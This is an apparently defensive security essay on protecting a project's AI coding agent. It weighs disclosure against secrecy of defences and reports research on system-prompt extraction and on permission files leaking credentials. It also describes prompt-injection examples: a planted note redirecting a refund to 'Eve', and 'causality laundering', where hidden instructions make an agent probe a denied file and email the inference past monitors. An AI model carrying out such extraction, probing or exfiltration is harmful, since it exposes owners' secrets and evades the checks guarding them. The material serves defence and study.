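A zero-sum game also assumes that the attacker will attack. In practice, someone who learns that a target is well defended may choose another one or give up, and both sides can then benefit from the disclosure. Vicki Bier, who studies how governments should divide money between possible terrorist targets, models this in *Choosing What to Protect* (2005). In her model, an attacker strikes only if the value of the target, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds what the attacker gives up by attacking. Visible protection lowers the chance of success, which can make an attack no longer worthwhile.

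*Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) gives a simple argument that the defender should announce such protection. It treats secrecy as simultaneous play and disclosure as moving first. A defender who moves first can always buy what they would have bought in secret, and the attacker will respond as before. The defender therefore does at least as well by disclosing, and does better if some other purchase would change the attacker's behaviour. The proof requires the attacker to have only one best response to the secret purchase.

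One of their illustrations shows how large the advantage can be. The chance of damage is

effort ÷ (10 × (effort + protection + 1))

where the attacker chooses the effort and the defender chooses the protection, and each unit costs its buyer 1. Damage is worth 25 to the attacker and costs the defender 500. Solving the game both ways gives these results:

| | Protection | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage | Defender's total cost |
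|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 1.27 | 0.11 | 0.48% | 3.65 |
| Announced | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |

The defender's total cost is the price of the protection plus the expected damage. Once the attacker can see 1.5 units of protection, no amount of effort is worth its price, so there is no attack. The defender can't get this result by keeping the protection secret. If attackers stayed away, the defender would be tempted to save money by buying less, and attackers who understand this won't assume that the defender has bought 1.5 units unless they can see them.

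Disclosing a defence doesn't always reduce the attacker's effort. When Zhuang and Bier raise the prize's value to the attacker from 25 to 500, the first units of protection make the attacker try harder. Effort rises from about 6 units with no protection to 12.5 at 11.5 units of protection, and only then starts to fall. The chance of damage still drops over that range, from 8.6% to 5%, but complete deterrence now takes 49 units of protection. Lowering the attacker's costs also makes deterrence harder. If effort cost the attacker a tenth as much in the original example, complete deterrence would take 24 units of protection instead of 1.5. The project agent faces this problem because a stranger with a script can file reports at almost no cost. Announcing a strong gate may discourage people who would have to design an attack by hand, but it probably won't deter automated attackers.

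### When strength is better hidden

Bier lists several situations in which disclosure can fail. A defender who has protected the wrong things would rather keep that secret, because disclosure would direct attackers to the valuable targets left exposed. Some hackers prefer well-defended systems because breaking into them brings prestige. An attacker who doesn't know what is valuable can learn it from what the owner protects, so a defender may want to set up a honeypot, a worthless system that looks valuable.

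Bier's case for openness also assumes that a defender can buy protection in any amount, with the first dollar achieving the most. Armed marshals on passenger flights don't fit this assumption. A flight either has a marshal or doesn't, and if everyone knew which flights had one, attackers would choose the others. Bier therefore expects marshals to deter more when passengers can't tell where they are. Fenaux and colleagues' defender faces the same problem, since a model either has a defence or lacks it. This explains why one line of research favours secrecy and the other favours disclosure. It also suggests the same compromise, which is to announce that some flights carry marshals but keep the list private.

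Secrecy can also help a defender whose strength attackers can't judge. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, assume that the attacker doesn't know which of two types of defender they face, for example one that is costly to attack or one that is easy to attack. Some defenders then do better by staying silent or misleading the attacker, so that they look like the less attractive target. In the version of the model where the attacker sees each period's defences at the start of the next, this works only once. An agent's owner can expect a similar limit if logs or comments make old settings public.

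A defender may also be wrong about what the attacker wants. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, found that a government that makes this mistake and announces its defences first may waste money on the targets it values most, or leave open less valued targets that the terrorist is willing to attack. Secrecy gives up the advantage of moving first but is less sensitive to such mistakes. The project's maintainers would make this mistake if they announced how well they guard the publishing key when the attackers only wanted free use of the computer that runs the tests.

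### Hidden car trackers

These models are theoretical, but car theft offers a real comparison of hidden and visible protection. Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in one of many possible places in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police switch the transmitter on and follow the signal. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied its introduction in American cities. Thieves can't see which cars have Lojack, so it doesn't make its owner's car less likely to be stolen.

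Lojack made all cars in its area safer. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research, every three devices installed in a central city prevented about one theft a year. Car theft in Boston fell by half after Lojack arrived. Other things may have contributed, but rates of other crimes changed little with Lojack, so a general drop in crime is a less likely explanation. The owners who paid for the device and their insurers together received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

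In Mexico, the presence of the same device was public. Ford installed it in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that the risk of theft for those cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. But thieves took about 22 more cars a year in states without the programme, mostly of the same models. Visible protection therefore moved roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts to people without it.

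An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), explains why hidden devices protect everyone. When thieves can't tell the cars apart, they have to treat each one as if it had the average chance of carrying a tracker. That chance was only 1.5% to 2% in the American cities, but it adds up for a workshop that strips stolen cars for parts. At 2%, a workshop that handles 50 cars a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker. Thieves are deterred even if they know the percentage, because they don't know which cars have trackers. Similarly, the attacker in the classifier game can know the odds and still be unable to use them.

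The difference matters most to someone responsible for many systems. If one project announces a strong gate, attackers may simply move to the next project. The supplier of a harness that hundreds of projects use could instead put decoy publishing keys in some of the projects' credentials folders. A decoy opens nothing and alerts the supplier when someone tries to use it. The supplier could announce that decoys exist, and even how many, without revealing which projects have them. Anyone who steals keys from many projects would then have to treat each project as a detection risk, since they couldn't tell which ones had decoys. Few maintainers would install decoys themselves, since most of the benefit goes to other projects, so the supplier would have to do it for them.

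## Protecting the agent's instructions and permission settings

An attacker may not need to guess how an agent works, because its owners have written most of it down. The project agent's maintainers have put it in the instructions they give the model and in the settings file that holds the gate's rules. An outsider can get the instructions by asking the agent for them, and the settings file if a maintainer publishes it by mistake.

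### What the model can repeat

With each request, a model reads its system instructions, also called the system prompt. The project agent's system prompt might tell it to read each bug report, run the tests, keep its comments short and stay out of the credentials folder. The harness also sends a list of tools, with the name, purpose and arguments of each. The model reads both as ordinary text, so it can repeat them to anyone who talks to it. Developers can train or instruct a model to refuse to repeat them, but it will not refuse every time.

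In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code for its system prompt and received 6,973 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions. Claude Code delegates some tasks to specialised subagents, which have their own instructions. The subagents at first refused the same request, but revealed their prompts when the researchers used the main agent to extract them. The prompts showed that the subagent for exploring a project's code is allowed only to read files, and that the one for running commands must avoid certain risky operations unless the user asks for them. An attacker who wanted to change a file would therefore know to target the subagent that runs commands.

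Other people had already recovered the exploring subagent's prompt by unpacking the program, and the extracted version scored 0.94 against it on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code's system prompt "isn't published", but everyone who installs the program has a copy they can take apart. Aitel's distinction between copied and hosted software applies here too, because anyone can study the built-in prompt on their own computer, but an outsider has to get the project maintainers' additions from the agent.

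### How often extraction works

Zheng and colleagues tested an automated attacker on 41 models from many suppliers, with up to 20 attempts per model, and reported that it succeeded against all of them. A single request was enough for 33 models, and the other eight required a longer conversation.

The 100% depends on how the researchers defined a successful extraction. For most of the models, nobody outside the supplier knows the true prompt, so they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts produced similar answers. A model that invented similar answers each time would also pass. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer when describing themselves, and six of those never named the right one. About 68% of the answers contained only a basic identity and general commitments such as being helpful and honest, 29% contained specific rules and priorities, and 2% (one model)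 contained the actual text. The researchers reached the models through a reseller's programming interface, where the customer normally writes the system prompt, so there may have been little to extract from some models.

The evidence is better for agents whose real prompts are public, because the extracted versions can be compared with them. xAI has published the prompt of its Grok assistant, and the extracted version scored 0.89 against it. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI are open-source coding agents, and the extracted versions of their prompts scored 0.87 and 0.67 respectively. A patient outsider can evidently learn the gist of many prompts, though seldom the exact wording, and the gist is enough for an attacker who wants to know which folders are off limits.

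An earlier test of real coding agents found more resistance. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) ran each attack ten times on each combination of agent and model and kept the best result. Existing extraction methods usually recovered nothing meaningful, but the paper's own, less direct methods did better. An agent that refuses a direct request may therefore still reveal the information when attacked less directly.

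OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose threat model rated questions about tools as a low risk, did very badly in security tests in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*, the developer Lucas Valbuena tested it with a tool called ZeroLeaks. It scored 2 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5. With Gemini 3 Pro, 84% of the extraction attempts worked, and the first attempt revealed the whole system prompt. Valbuena warned that anyone able to message an OpenClaw agent could also get its tool settings and its memory files, where the agent keeps notes between sessions.

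These scores come from one tool, and a different set of tests would give different ones. The comparison between models is still useful because the agent software was the same each time. An owner who switches models can lose much of the protection without changing any settings, and could also gain some. Suppliers have since replaced all three models, so the scores are a poor guide to how an agent would perform today.

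### Telling the model to keep quiet

The obvious remedy is to add a line to the prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with prompts they had written themselves, so they knew the correct text. They compared no protection, a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and a long instruction that described known kinds of extraction attempt and how to respond to each. The figures show how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt, so lower is better for the prompt's owner.

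| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the average by 6% and the detailed one by 18%, but Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the plain instruction than without it. Two prompts for similar assistants would resemble each other even if they shared no secrets, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the prompt leaked. The figures are better for comparing the columns than for judging how much an attacker learned.

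Secrecy instructions also have drawbacks. tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's site, argues that they make the model evasive with ordinary users, lead it to refuse harmless questions that sound like requests for the prompt, and signal to attackers that the prompt contains something worth having. If so, a maintainer who adds the plain instruction to the project agent regularly annoys honest contributors for very little protection.

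### Controls that survive a leaked prompt

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises owners not to treat the prompt as secret or rely on it to enforce security. If a prompt describes who may do what, OWASP considers the serious fault to be that the application relies on the model to enforce those permissions. Attackers can also work out many of the rules without seeing the prompt, by using the system and watching the results.

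Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, also applies to prompts. Credentials should be stored where the model cannot read them. Ordinary code outside the model should decide what each user may do, because code gives the same answer every time and an auditor can check it. When tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with the fewest privileges its job requires. Anthropic similarly says that instructions in a prompt influence what the model in Claude Code tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

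The project's maintainers can check their prompt by imagining it published on the project's front page. Publishing the instruction to stay out of the credentials folder would do no harm if the gate also blocks the folder. If the instruction is the only protection, the maintainers need a gate rule even if nobody ever extracts the prompt.

An owner who has done this can go further and publish the prompt, as xAI has. Zheng and colleagues treat Grok's openness about its instructions as a design choice, not a vulnerability. The prompt was hard to keep secret anyway, and publishing it lets users check what the supplier has told the model to do. It also removes the temptation to include anything that would be dangerous to reveal.

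There is still a case for hiding some details, and OWASP's own entry supports part of it. One of its examples is a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, which would help an attacker choose a suitable attack. Another is a bank chatbot's prompt that contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an extracted prompt a "blueprint" for getting past an agent's safeguards. Zheng and colleagues explain that if a prompt allows more detailed answers in an educational setting, an attacker who reads it will claim to be a teacher.

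The bank's limit is a weak example because customers need to know their own limit, and it still works when everyone knows it, as long as the bank's payment system enforces it. The teacher is a stronger example because no ordinary program can decide whether a question is educational. When the control is the model's judgement, an attacker who knows the wording of its instructions can write to fit them, just as an attacker who knows the injection detector's threshold can write to fit that. Keeping the wording private delays attackers, though the extraction results suggest not for long.

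The owner can protect many sensitive facts more simply by leaving them out of the prompt. The bank's chatbot needs the customer's limit to answer questions about it, but it does not need the amount at which staff start to review transfers. The project agent does not need the detector's threshold or the day a maintainer reads the log. OWASP's first recommendation is to move such information, including the application's roles and permission structure, to systems the model does not directly access.

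### Answering someone who asks what the agent can do

Most people who ask an agent what it can do want to use it properly, and they should get a useful answer. It should cover what the agent does, what it will not do for this user, which actions need a person's approval, and whom to contact about anything else. A stranger who put the question to the project agent in a bug report could receive this reply:

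> I read bug reports, run this project's tests and post what I find. I can't change the code or publish new versions, but you can ask a maintainer to.

An attacker learns almost nothing from this reply, since the agent's earlier comments already show most of what it says. The reply leaves out the list of allowed commands, the detector and the log. If the stranger asks how the project screens reports, the agent can say that it does not discuss this. It should not claim that no screening exists, because that would mislead honest contributors whose reports had disappeared, and an attacker would have little reason to believe it.

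The maintainers should write the answer themselves rather than let the model write it. The model's answer can be wrong, as it was for the eleven models that named the wrong developer. It can also be incomplete, since the model can't mention a tool that the harness has removed from its context.

Someone entitled to the full list of permission rules should get it from the harness. In Claude Code, the `/permissions` command shows the user every rule and the file it comes from. The project agent posts in public, and maintainers can read the settings themselves, so the agent should give the public answer even to an account that appears to belong to a maintainer.

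### How approvals build up a settings file

Claude Code keeps a user's personal rules for a project in a file called `.claude/settings.local.json`. Users rarely write it by hand. When the model tries to run a command that no rule covers, the harness shows the user the command, and the user can approve it once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The last option adds an allow rule to the file that applies to every later session in the same project.

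Some saved permission rules are patterns that match more than one command. In Anthropic's example, approving the command that runs a project's tests saves a rule that also covers that command with anything added after it. Other rules record one exact command, including everything the user or the model typed into it, so a password in the command is also saved in the file that stores the rule.

An approval for one exact command permits very little, but it may store any secret the command contains. Approving a pattern instead avoids storing the secret but may permit much more. For example, approving every use of `curl`, a program that fetches and sends data over the internet, lets a hijacked agent contact any website.

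A file with either kind of rule is supposed to stay on one computer. Programmers record a project's history with a tool called git, saving each set of changes as a commit, which they can copy to a public site such as GitHub. The first time Claude Code writes the local settings file in a git project, it adds the file to git's ignore list. Teams that want common rules use a different file, `.claude/settings.json`, which Anthropic expects them to commit and share. If the project is public, anyone can read that file, so the team should write it as a public document.

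### What published permissions give away

UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 of the local files from public GitHub projects in order to see what developers let Claude Code do without asking. Many had approved whole programs with any arguments:

| Program allowed with any arguments | Share of files | What a hijacked agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` | 22.2% | Delete files |
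| `curl` | 21.3% | Download an attacker's program, or send files out |
| `git push` | 19.7% | Copy changes to GitHub without review |
| `python` | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
| `bash` | 2.6% | Run any command at all |

Only 1.1% of the files had any deny rules. The risk from this is reduced because Claude Code normally asks the user before running a command that no rule covers. Deny rules matter most to users who have already approved broad permissions, because the rules override those approvals. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a command catches the usual way of writing it but is not a security boundary around the program. It recommends sandboxing for firm limits on files and network access, because a sandbox restricts what a command can reach however it is written.

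Figures like these also go out of date as the harness changes. UpGuard was concerned that 29% of files allowed `find`, a search program that can also run other commands. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a general rule allowing `find` does not approve using it to run other commands, and Claude Code prompts the user for approval in its normal mode. Developers who publish a personal settings file may also be less careful than those who don't, so the sample may not be representative.

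UpGuard says that the files pose "minimal inherent risk" because they hold no credentials, but it later describes 8,341 entries as "valuable reconnaissance". The file paths in those entries included the developer's user name, and some also revealed a legal name or an employer.

Both assessments are partly right. Knowing a permission does not let anyone use it, so an attacker still has to get malicious instructions in front of the agent, and the model still has to follow them. A file with a few narrow rules and no personal details is close to harmless. But about 79 in 100 of these developers had not approved `curl` in general, so an attack that depends on it would ask them for approval. An attacker who reads the files first can send the attack to just the other 21, which saves effort and, more importantly, avoids 79 chances of someone noticing. UpGuard's study shows that one outsider can easily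 collect thousands of these files and sort them by weakness.

Under the test for deciding what to hide, a rule that allows any use of `curl` is a weakness that the owner should fix whether or not the file is public. Names and employers, however, are worth keeping out of the file from the start, because the owner cannot change them after a leak and an attacker can use them to make a fraudulent email more convincing.

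Settings that switch protections off may be the most useful ones for an attacker to find. Deng and colleagues note that OpenClaw's users can disable its checks on add-ons and its sandbox. An attacker could therefore learn from a published OpenClaw configuration which agents will run an untrusted add-on without restriction.

### Credentials in the same files

UpGuard assumed that the files contained no credentials, which appears to be true of about 99% of them. In early November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported a larger search. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, it found 104,185 public copies of the local settings file, of which 1,122 held at least one real secret and together contained 1,379 different secrets. The widely reported total of 2,539 secrets, from 1,994 projects, also includes those found in older versions of the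 file, the shared settings file and saved chat transcripts.

More than a third of the 1,379 credentials gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins to public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service. Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Most belonged to individual developers, but the files also exposed credentials from 63 organisations, and one file contained the owner's password for a medical-records app's database.

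The settings file can leak through published packages as well as public code projects. npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and its publishing tool builds each package from the project's folder. The tool includes the settings file without warning unless the developer excludes it. Lakera, an AI security company, examined about 46,500 new and updated packages and found the file in 428 of them, with credentials in 33. That is one in thirteen, compared with about one in ninety in Apiiro's search, though the two rates are not strictly comparable because Lakera included test passwords. Some of the files held tokens for publishing to npm, and anyone with such a token could release a malicious new version under the developer's name.

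Radware's *The New .env* describes the same problem in the instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. A stranger can find a secret from one of these files in the public project or get it from the agent, which has it in context. Attackers who break into the computer can also read the files. MITRE (2026) reports that an attacker can collect credentials for every connected service from an OpenClaw agent's configuration.

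These numbers are small compared with the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted in public GitHub commits during 2025. Settings files stand out because ordinary secret scanners often miss them. Of Apiiro's 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215. Scanners mostly look for the recognisable formats of keys, but a password typed into a command can be any ordinary word.

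### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to Apiiro's findings on the forum Hacker News. He said that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets from what it saves, and that his team would try a basic secret scan and other measures, which might not solve the problem completely. He added that Claude Code configures git to ignore the file when creating it, so the exposed copies must have come from people who made the file by hand and committed it.

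Apiiro's evidence suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The instruction to ignore the file sits in the developer's personal git settings and is not copied with the project. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, it does not cover a copy of the project on another computer, a file already committed, or a folder that becomes a git project only later. Claude also co-authored the commit in 539 of the 1,105 projects with real secrets, so in those cases the agent had helped to record the file that its maker says should never be there.

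Cherny advised developers to use auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, reviews each action instead of the user. This should leave fewer rules in the file that could leak, and deny and ask rules still apply. However, the user loses a written list of what the agent may do, which is useful to owners as well as attackers. Credentials could also still be exposed in the same way in auto mode. When a reader pointed this out, Cherny replied, "Yeah good catch."

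### Cleaning up and staying clean

The steps below are ordered for a project that has not yet leaked anything. An owner who finds a live credential exposed publicly should start with the last step, because Apiiro advises replacing credentials before cleaning up files.

1. **Narrow the rules.** Delete approvals that nobody needs, and replace any rule that covers a whole program with rules for the particular operations the agent uses. Anthropic's example is to allow the git command that displays a project's history and not all of git. Add ask rules for deleting and publishing, and use a sandbox to restrict the network. This comes first because it limits the damage if a later step fails: strangers gain little from a list of narrow permissions.
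2. **Move secrets out of commands, settings and instructions.** A secrets manager can store a password and supply it to a command through an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to programs. The command then contains only the name. This also resolves the conflict between patterns and exact commands, because a narrow rule no longer has any secret to record. Setting the variable inside the command defeats the purpose, since the password is then part of the command again.
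3. **Exclude the files.** Add the local settings file to the project's own `.gitignore`, which travels with every copy of the project, and exclude the whole `.claude` folder from published packages. Do the same for the folders of other agents. Git goes on tracking a file that someone has already committed, so remove existing copies from tracking first. A company can also block the file by name on its server. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that its version of this block checks only newly added files, and that a rule set for a group of projects does not reach projects that already exist.
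4. **Scan for rules as well as keys.** Search every project for the files by name, including old versions, published packages and saved transcripts. Run two secret scanners, which together caught about four-fifths of Apiiro's files, and then read what remains. A scanner that looks for keys will pass a file that allows any command and names the developer's employer, so look separately for broad approvals, disabled protections and personal names in file paths.
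5. **Rotate what escaped.** To rotate a credential is to cancel it and issue a new one. Do this for every credential that the file has ever held, because deleting the file leaves the secret in the project's history and in other people's copies. Lakera adds that npm packages are permanent, and that marking a version as obsolete does not remove it.

Suppose a maintainer of the project agent once approved a release command that contained the publishing key, and the settings file later became public. The maintainers should cancel the key that day, even if nobody seems to have used it. They should then check the project's published versions for any that none of them released.

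## Wording the response when an action is denied

Even if the maintainers of the project agent keep its rules out of the prompt and public files, a stranger may still learn them by asking the agent to do things it isn't allowed to do. Every denial has some visible result, such as an error message, a sentence in the agent's comment, an unusual delay or no comment at all. Denial feedback means whatever the agent, the user or an outsider can observe when the gate denies an action. Honest users and the agent working for them need this feedback to find out what they can do instead, but attackers often read the same message to find out what to try next.

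### What a denial confirms

Suppose a stranger's bug report mentions a file in the credentials folder, and the project agent tries to open it. A "permission denied" error means the file presumably exists, while "not found" means it doesn't. If the agent repeats the error in its comment, the stranger learns something about the folder's contents even though the agent never opened the folder. Working out from a response whether something exists, without seeing it, is called existence inference.

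OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind until February 2026. It keeps a list of programs that it treats as safe to run, and it checked the files named in each command before deciding whether to allow the command. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw safeBins file-existence oracle information disclosure* (2026), the decision could depend on whether a file existed on the computer. An attacker could try different file names and compare the outcomes to find out which secrets and settings files were there. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, at 4.3 out of 10, because it reveals a little information and doesn't let an attacker change anything.

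The decision itself revealed whether the file existed, so better wording would not have fixed this flaw. OpenClaw's developers changed the gate to judge only the text of the command and no longer look for the file. Other gates can do the same. If the project agent's gate denies every path in the credentials folder before anything touches the disk, it denies requests for real and invented files alike.

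Websites have the same problem, and they commonly show the same "not found" page whether the visitor lacks permission or has mistyped the address. This can mislead a legitimate user who has logged in with the wrong account into thinking the page is gone. An agent can do better by using words that are true in both cases, such as "I can't open that file", which is accurate whether the file is missing or off limits.

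### Counting the answers

As with the gate's list of 20 commands, the harm depends on how many answers a stranger can collect. Suppose the report lists 12 files in the credentials folder, each named after a different publishing service, and the agent's comment gives "permission denied" or "not found" for each. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely, so the stranger's 12 answers contain up to 12 bits, enough to identify one of 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of services.

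The total is lower if the stranger could have guessed some of the answers. When a file exists with probability p, the average information in one answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5. If the stranger expects only one file in ten to exist, each answer reveals 0.47 bits on average, and all 12 reveal about 5.6 bits.

More detailed errors reveal more. Suppose the harness has four reason codes: no such file, closed folder, needs a maintainer's approval, and contents look like a credential. Four distinguishable responses carry up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits each, so probing 12 paths yields up to 24 bits. The last code is especially revealing because it confirms that the file exists, that it probably holds a credential, and that some program inspects file contents.

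The maintainers could merge the four codes into one response, but this hides which code applied only if the text, the status and the timing all match. The status is the machine-readable result sent with a message, such as the number a website sends with each page. A shared "not found" page achieves little if its status number still distinguishes a forbidden page from a missing one. Timing is harder to match. The several seconds a model takes to write a comment will usually hide small differences in the gate's speed. But if one of the four codes means that the harness asked a maintainer and waited, that response may arrive an hour after the others, and the delay would reveal the code even if the wording were identical.

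Merging the responses also doesn't hide whether the gate allowed or denied the action. If all 12 paths are in the credentials folder and get the same response, the stranger learns nothing about which files exist. But if the paths are scattered across the project, the agent will open some and not others, and the stranger can still learn up to 12 bits about its permissions. A useful gate has to deny some actions, so it will always reveal a little to someone who can see its effects.

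The harness can limit how many answers one person gets. It could stop working on a report after three denials and pass it to a maintainer, so a report listing 12 closed files would get three answers instead of 12. The stranger could file more reports, but each one would add evidence to the log.

### Causality laundering

The project agent might draw a conclusion from a denial and include it in a later message, rather than repeat the error word for word. Software that looks for leaks won't recognise the conclusion. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes such an attack. In its main example, hidden instructions make an agent try to read a protected system file, and the gate denies the call. The agent concludes that the file exists, because the error concerned permission, then says so in an email. The email is short, contains no password and copies nothing from any file, so the usual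 checks let it through.

Chinaei's definition of causality laundering has four parts:

1. The gate denies an action.
2. A later action has an effect that others can observe, such as sending data out.
3. No data returned by a tool connects the two actions.
4. The denial influenced the later action, so the agent would have behaved differently if it had never tried the denied action or never seen the denial.

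In the simplest variant, shown in the example, the agent probes once and immediately reports what it inferred. In the second, it makes a series of probes and sends out the combined results, as in the 12 paths. In the third, it passes the result through a harmless tool before sending it. For instance, it might use a calculator to turn the result into a number and send that in a message, so that nothing in the message resembles the original request.

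Many defences against data theft label the data that each tool returns and track those labels, so they can stop the agent from sending labelled data to a stranger. A denied call returns no data to label. Other defences draw a graph of which tool results fed into which later calls, but they usually leave out calls that never ran. A third type replays the session without a suspicious piece of text to see whether the agent would still act the same way, but it tests text from outside, and the denial comes from the gate.

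Chinaei's proposed monitor, ARM, sits between the agent and its tools. It adds each denial to its graph and links that denial to the next tool call, because it cannot look inside the model to see what the denial influenced. It then blocks any call that such a link reaches. ARM uses fixed rules rather than a model, and it took less than a millisecond per decision in Chinaei's tests.

The evidence for ARM is thin. Chinaei wrote three attack scenarios by hand and compared ARM with a simpler version that checks only whether a value appeared earlier in the session. ARM blocked all three and the simpler version missed all three. Only one scenario involves a denial, and the others test different features of the graph. Chinaei designed each scenario to need a feature the simpler version lacked, and says the simpler version does not represent the leading tracking systems. The comparison shows that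 the rule works when its conditions are met, but not how often real agents leak in this way, since Chinaei reports no large test with current models.

The rule can also block harmless calls. Chinaei did not measure how often, but it would probably happen often, because denials are common in ordinary work. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested another gate on 1,390 simulated customer-service sessions with no attackers, and it blocked 983 calls. The two smallest of their five models made 71% of the blocked calls, so a more capable agent would get fewer denials, but it would still get some. Blocking a legitimate call can also end the task. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined nine cases in which a different guard blocked something the user had authorised, and the agent failed to achieve the authorised result in all nine.

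The algorithm as published looks stricter still. When ARM blocks the call after a denial, that block is itself a denial, so ARM would link it to the next call and block that too. A single denial could then block every later call in the session. Yet Chinaei warns that ARM may miss leaks that pass through several allowed calls, which could not happen if no call got through. Anyone who wants to use ARM would need to test which description is right.

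The project agent's last tool call usually posts its comment. If the call before that was a denied read, ARM would block the comment, and the person who filed the report would get no answer. A stranger could then detect denials by noticing which reports go unanswered. The maintainers could instead let the agent post only a fixed comment after a denial. The model then couldn't add what it inferred, but the comment would still show that something went wrong.

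### The value of an explanation

Uninformative denial messages would be the simplest way to prevent leaks, but an agent that doesn't know why a call failed may abandon a task it could have finished. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) describes a gate designed to help the agent recover. For each proposed call, a model answers five fixed questions: whether the user wants an action at all, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the arguments fit the request. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision to allow or deny the call. If the gate denies it, the harness gives the agent the reason in place of a tool result.

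In their example, a user asks an agent to refund an overpayment to Bob. The transaction list contains a planted note telling the agent to pay Eve. The gate denies the payment to Eve and returns a warning that the recipient doesn't match the user's request. The agent then pays Bob.

Ma and colleagues tested how much the reasons help. They chose 70 attacked tasks in which the gate had to deny something, and ran them with three kinds of response on a single model, MiniMax-M2.7. They report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

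| Response to a denied call | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Denied at least twice, among runs with a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reason | 42 of 70 (60.00%) | 0 | 56.25% |
| Generic message | 37 of 70 (52.86%) | 0 | 70.00% |
| Silence | 35 of 70 (50.00%) | 2 of 70 (2.86%) | 76.74% |

The full reason did best on every measure shown, but the differences are small. It beat silence by seven tasks. If the runs were independent, that gap would be about 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The last column compares slightly different sets of tasks because the agent did not run into a denial every time.

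The two successful attacks under silence are also doubtful. In their main experiment with the same model, Ma and colleagues found that the benchmark had wrongly counted six attacks on MetaPermit as successful. The attacker's text had appeared only in the model's private reasoning, where the model was rejecting it. They did not report checking the two attacks under silence for the same error.

More importantly, the test did not measure what an outsider learned. The attacks were fixed texts that could not change in response to a denial, so even a very revealing message would not have made the results worse. The separate test in which the injected text contained the gate's rules did not measure this either, only whether the gate let malicious calls through.

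Sankar and colleagues compared explained and unexplained denials on a larger scale, in the same 1,390 customer-service sessions. Their gate returned either a bare notice that the call had not run or an explanation, which gave the rule the call broke and a hint such as asking the customer to confirm. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and denied actions that the agent later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. Task completion rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but a gap at least that large would appear about 13% of the time if the explanation made no difference. All five models came from the Qwen family, and again nobody measured what the messages revealed.

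Fewer repeated denials may help security in a way that neither group examined. If the project agent keeps retrying blocked calls because it doesn't understand why they were denied, its log fills with denials that look like probes. An agent that understands the problem and stops produces fewer of them, so the maintainers can spot a real probe more easily.

A denial message can give the cause, the next step, or both, and the next step may be more useful. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested error messages from tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When a call failed because of a missing permission, agents never recovered if they saw only a generic notice or only the cause. They recovered in 28% of trials when the message told them to re-authorise, and in 53% when it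 also named the login tool. These figures are averages over five models.

When the agent had made a mistake in its own call, such as leaving out a field, recovery stayed within four percentage points of the rate with the generic notice, whatever the wording. This suggests that an owner can often leave out the sensitive cause and still give the next step. However, the test involved missing logins, which the agent could fix with a tool it already had. The project agent has no legitimate way to open the credentials folder, so its next step is to continue with the rest of the task or leave the matter to a maintainer.

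### Attackers who read the explanation

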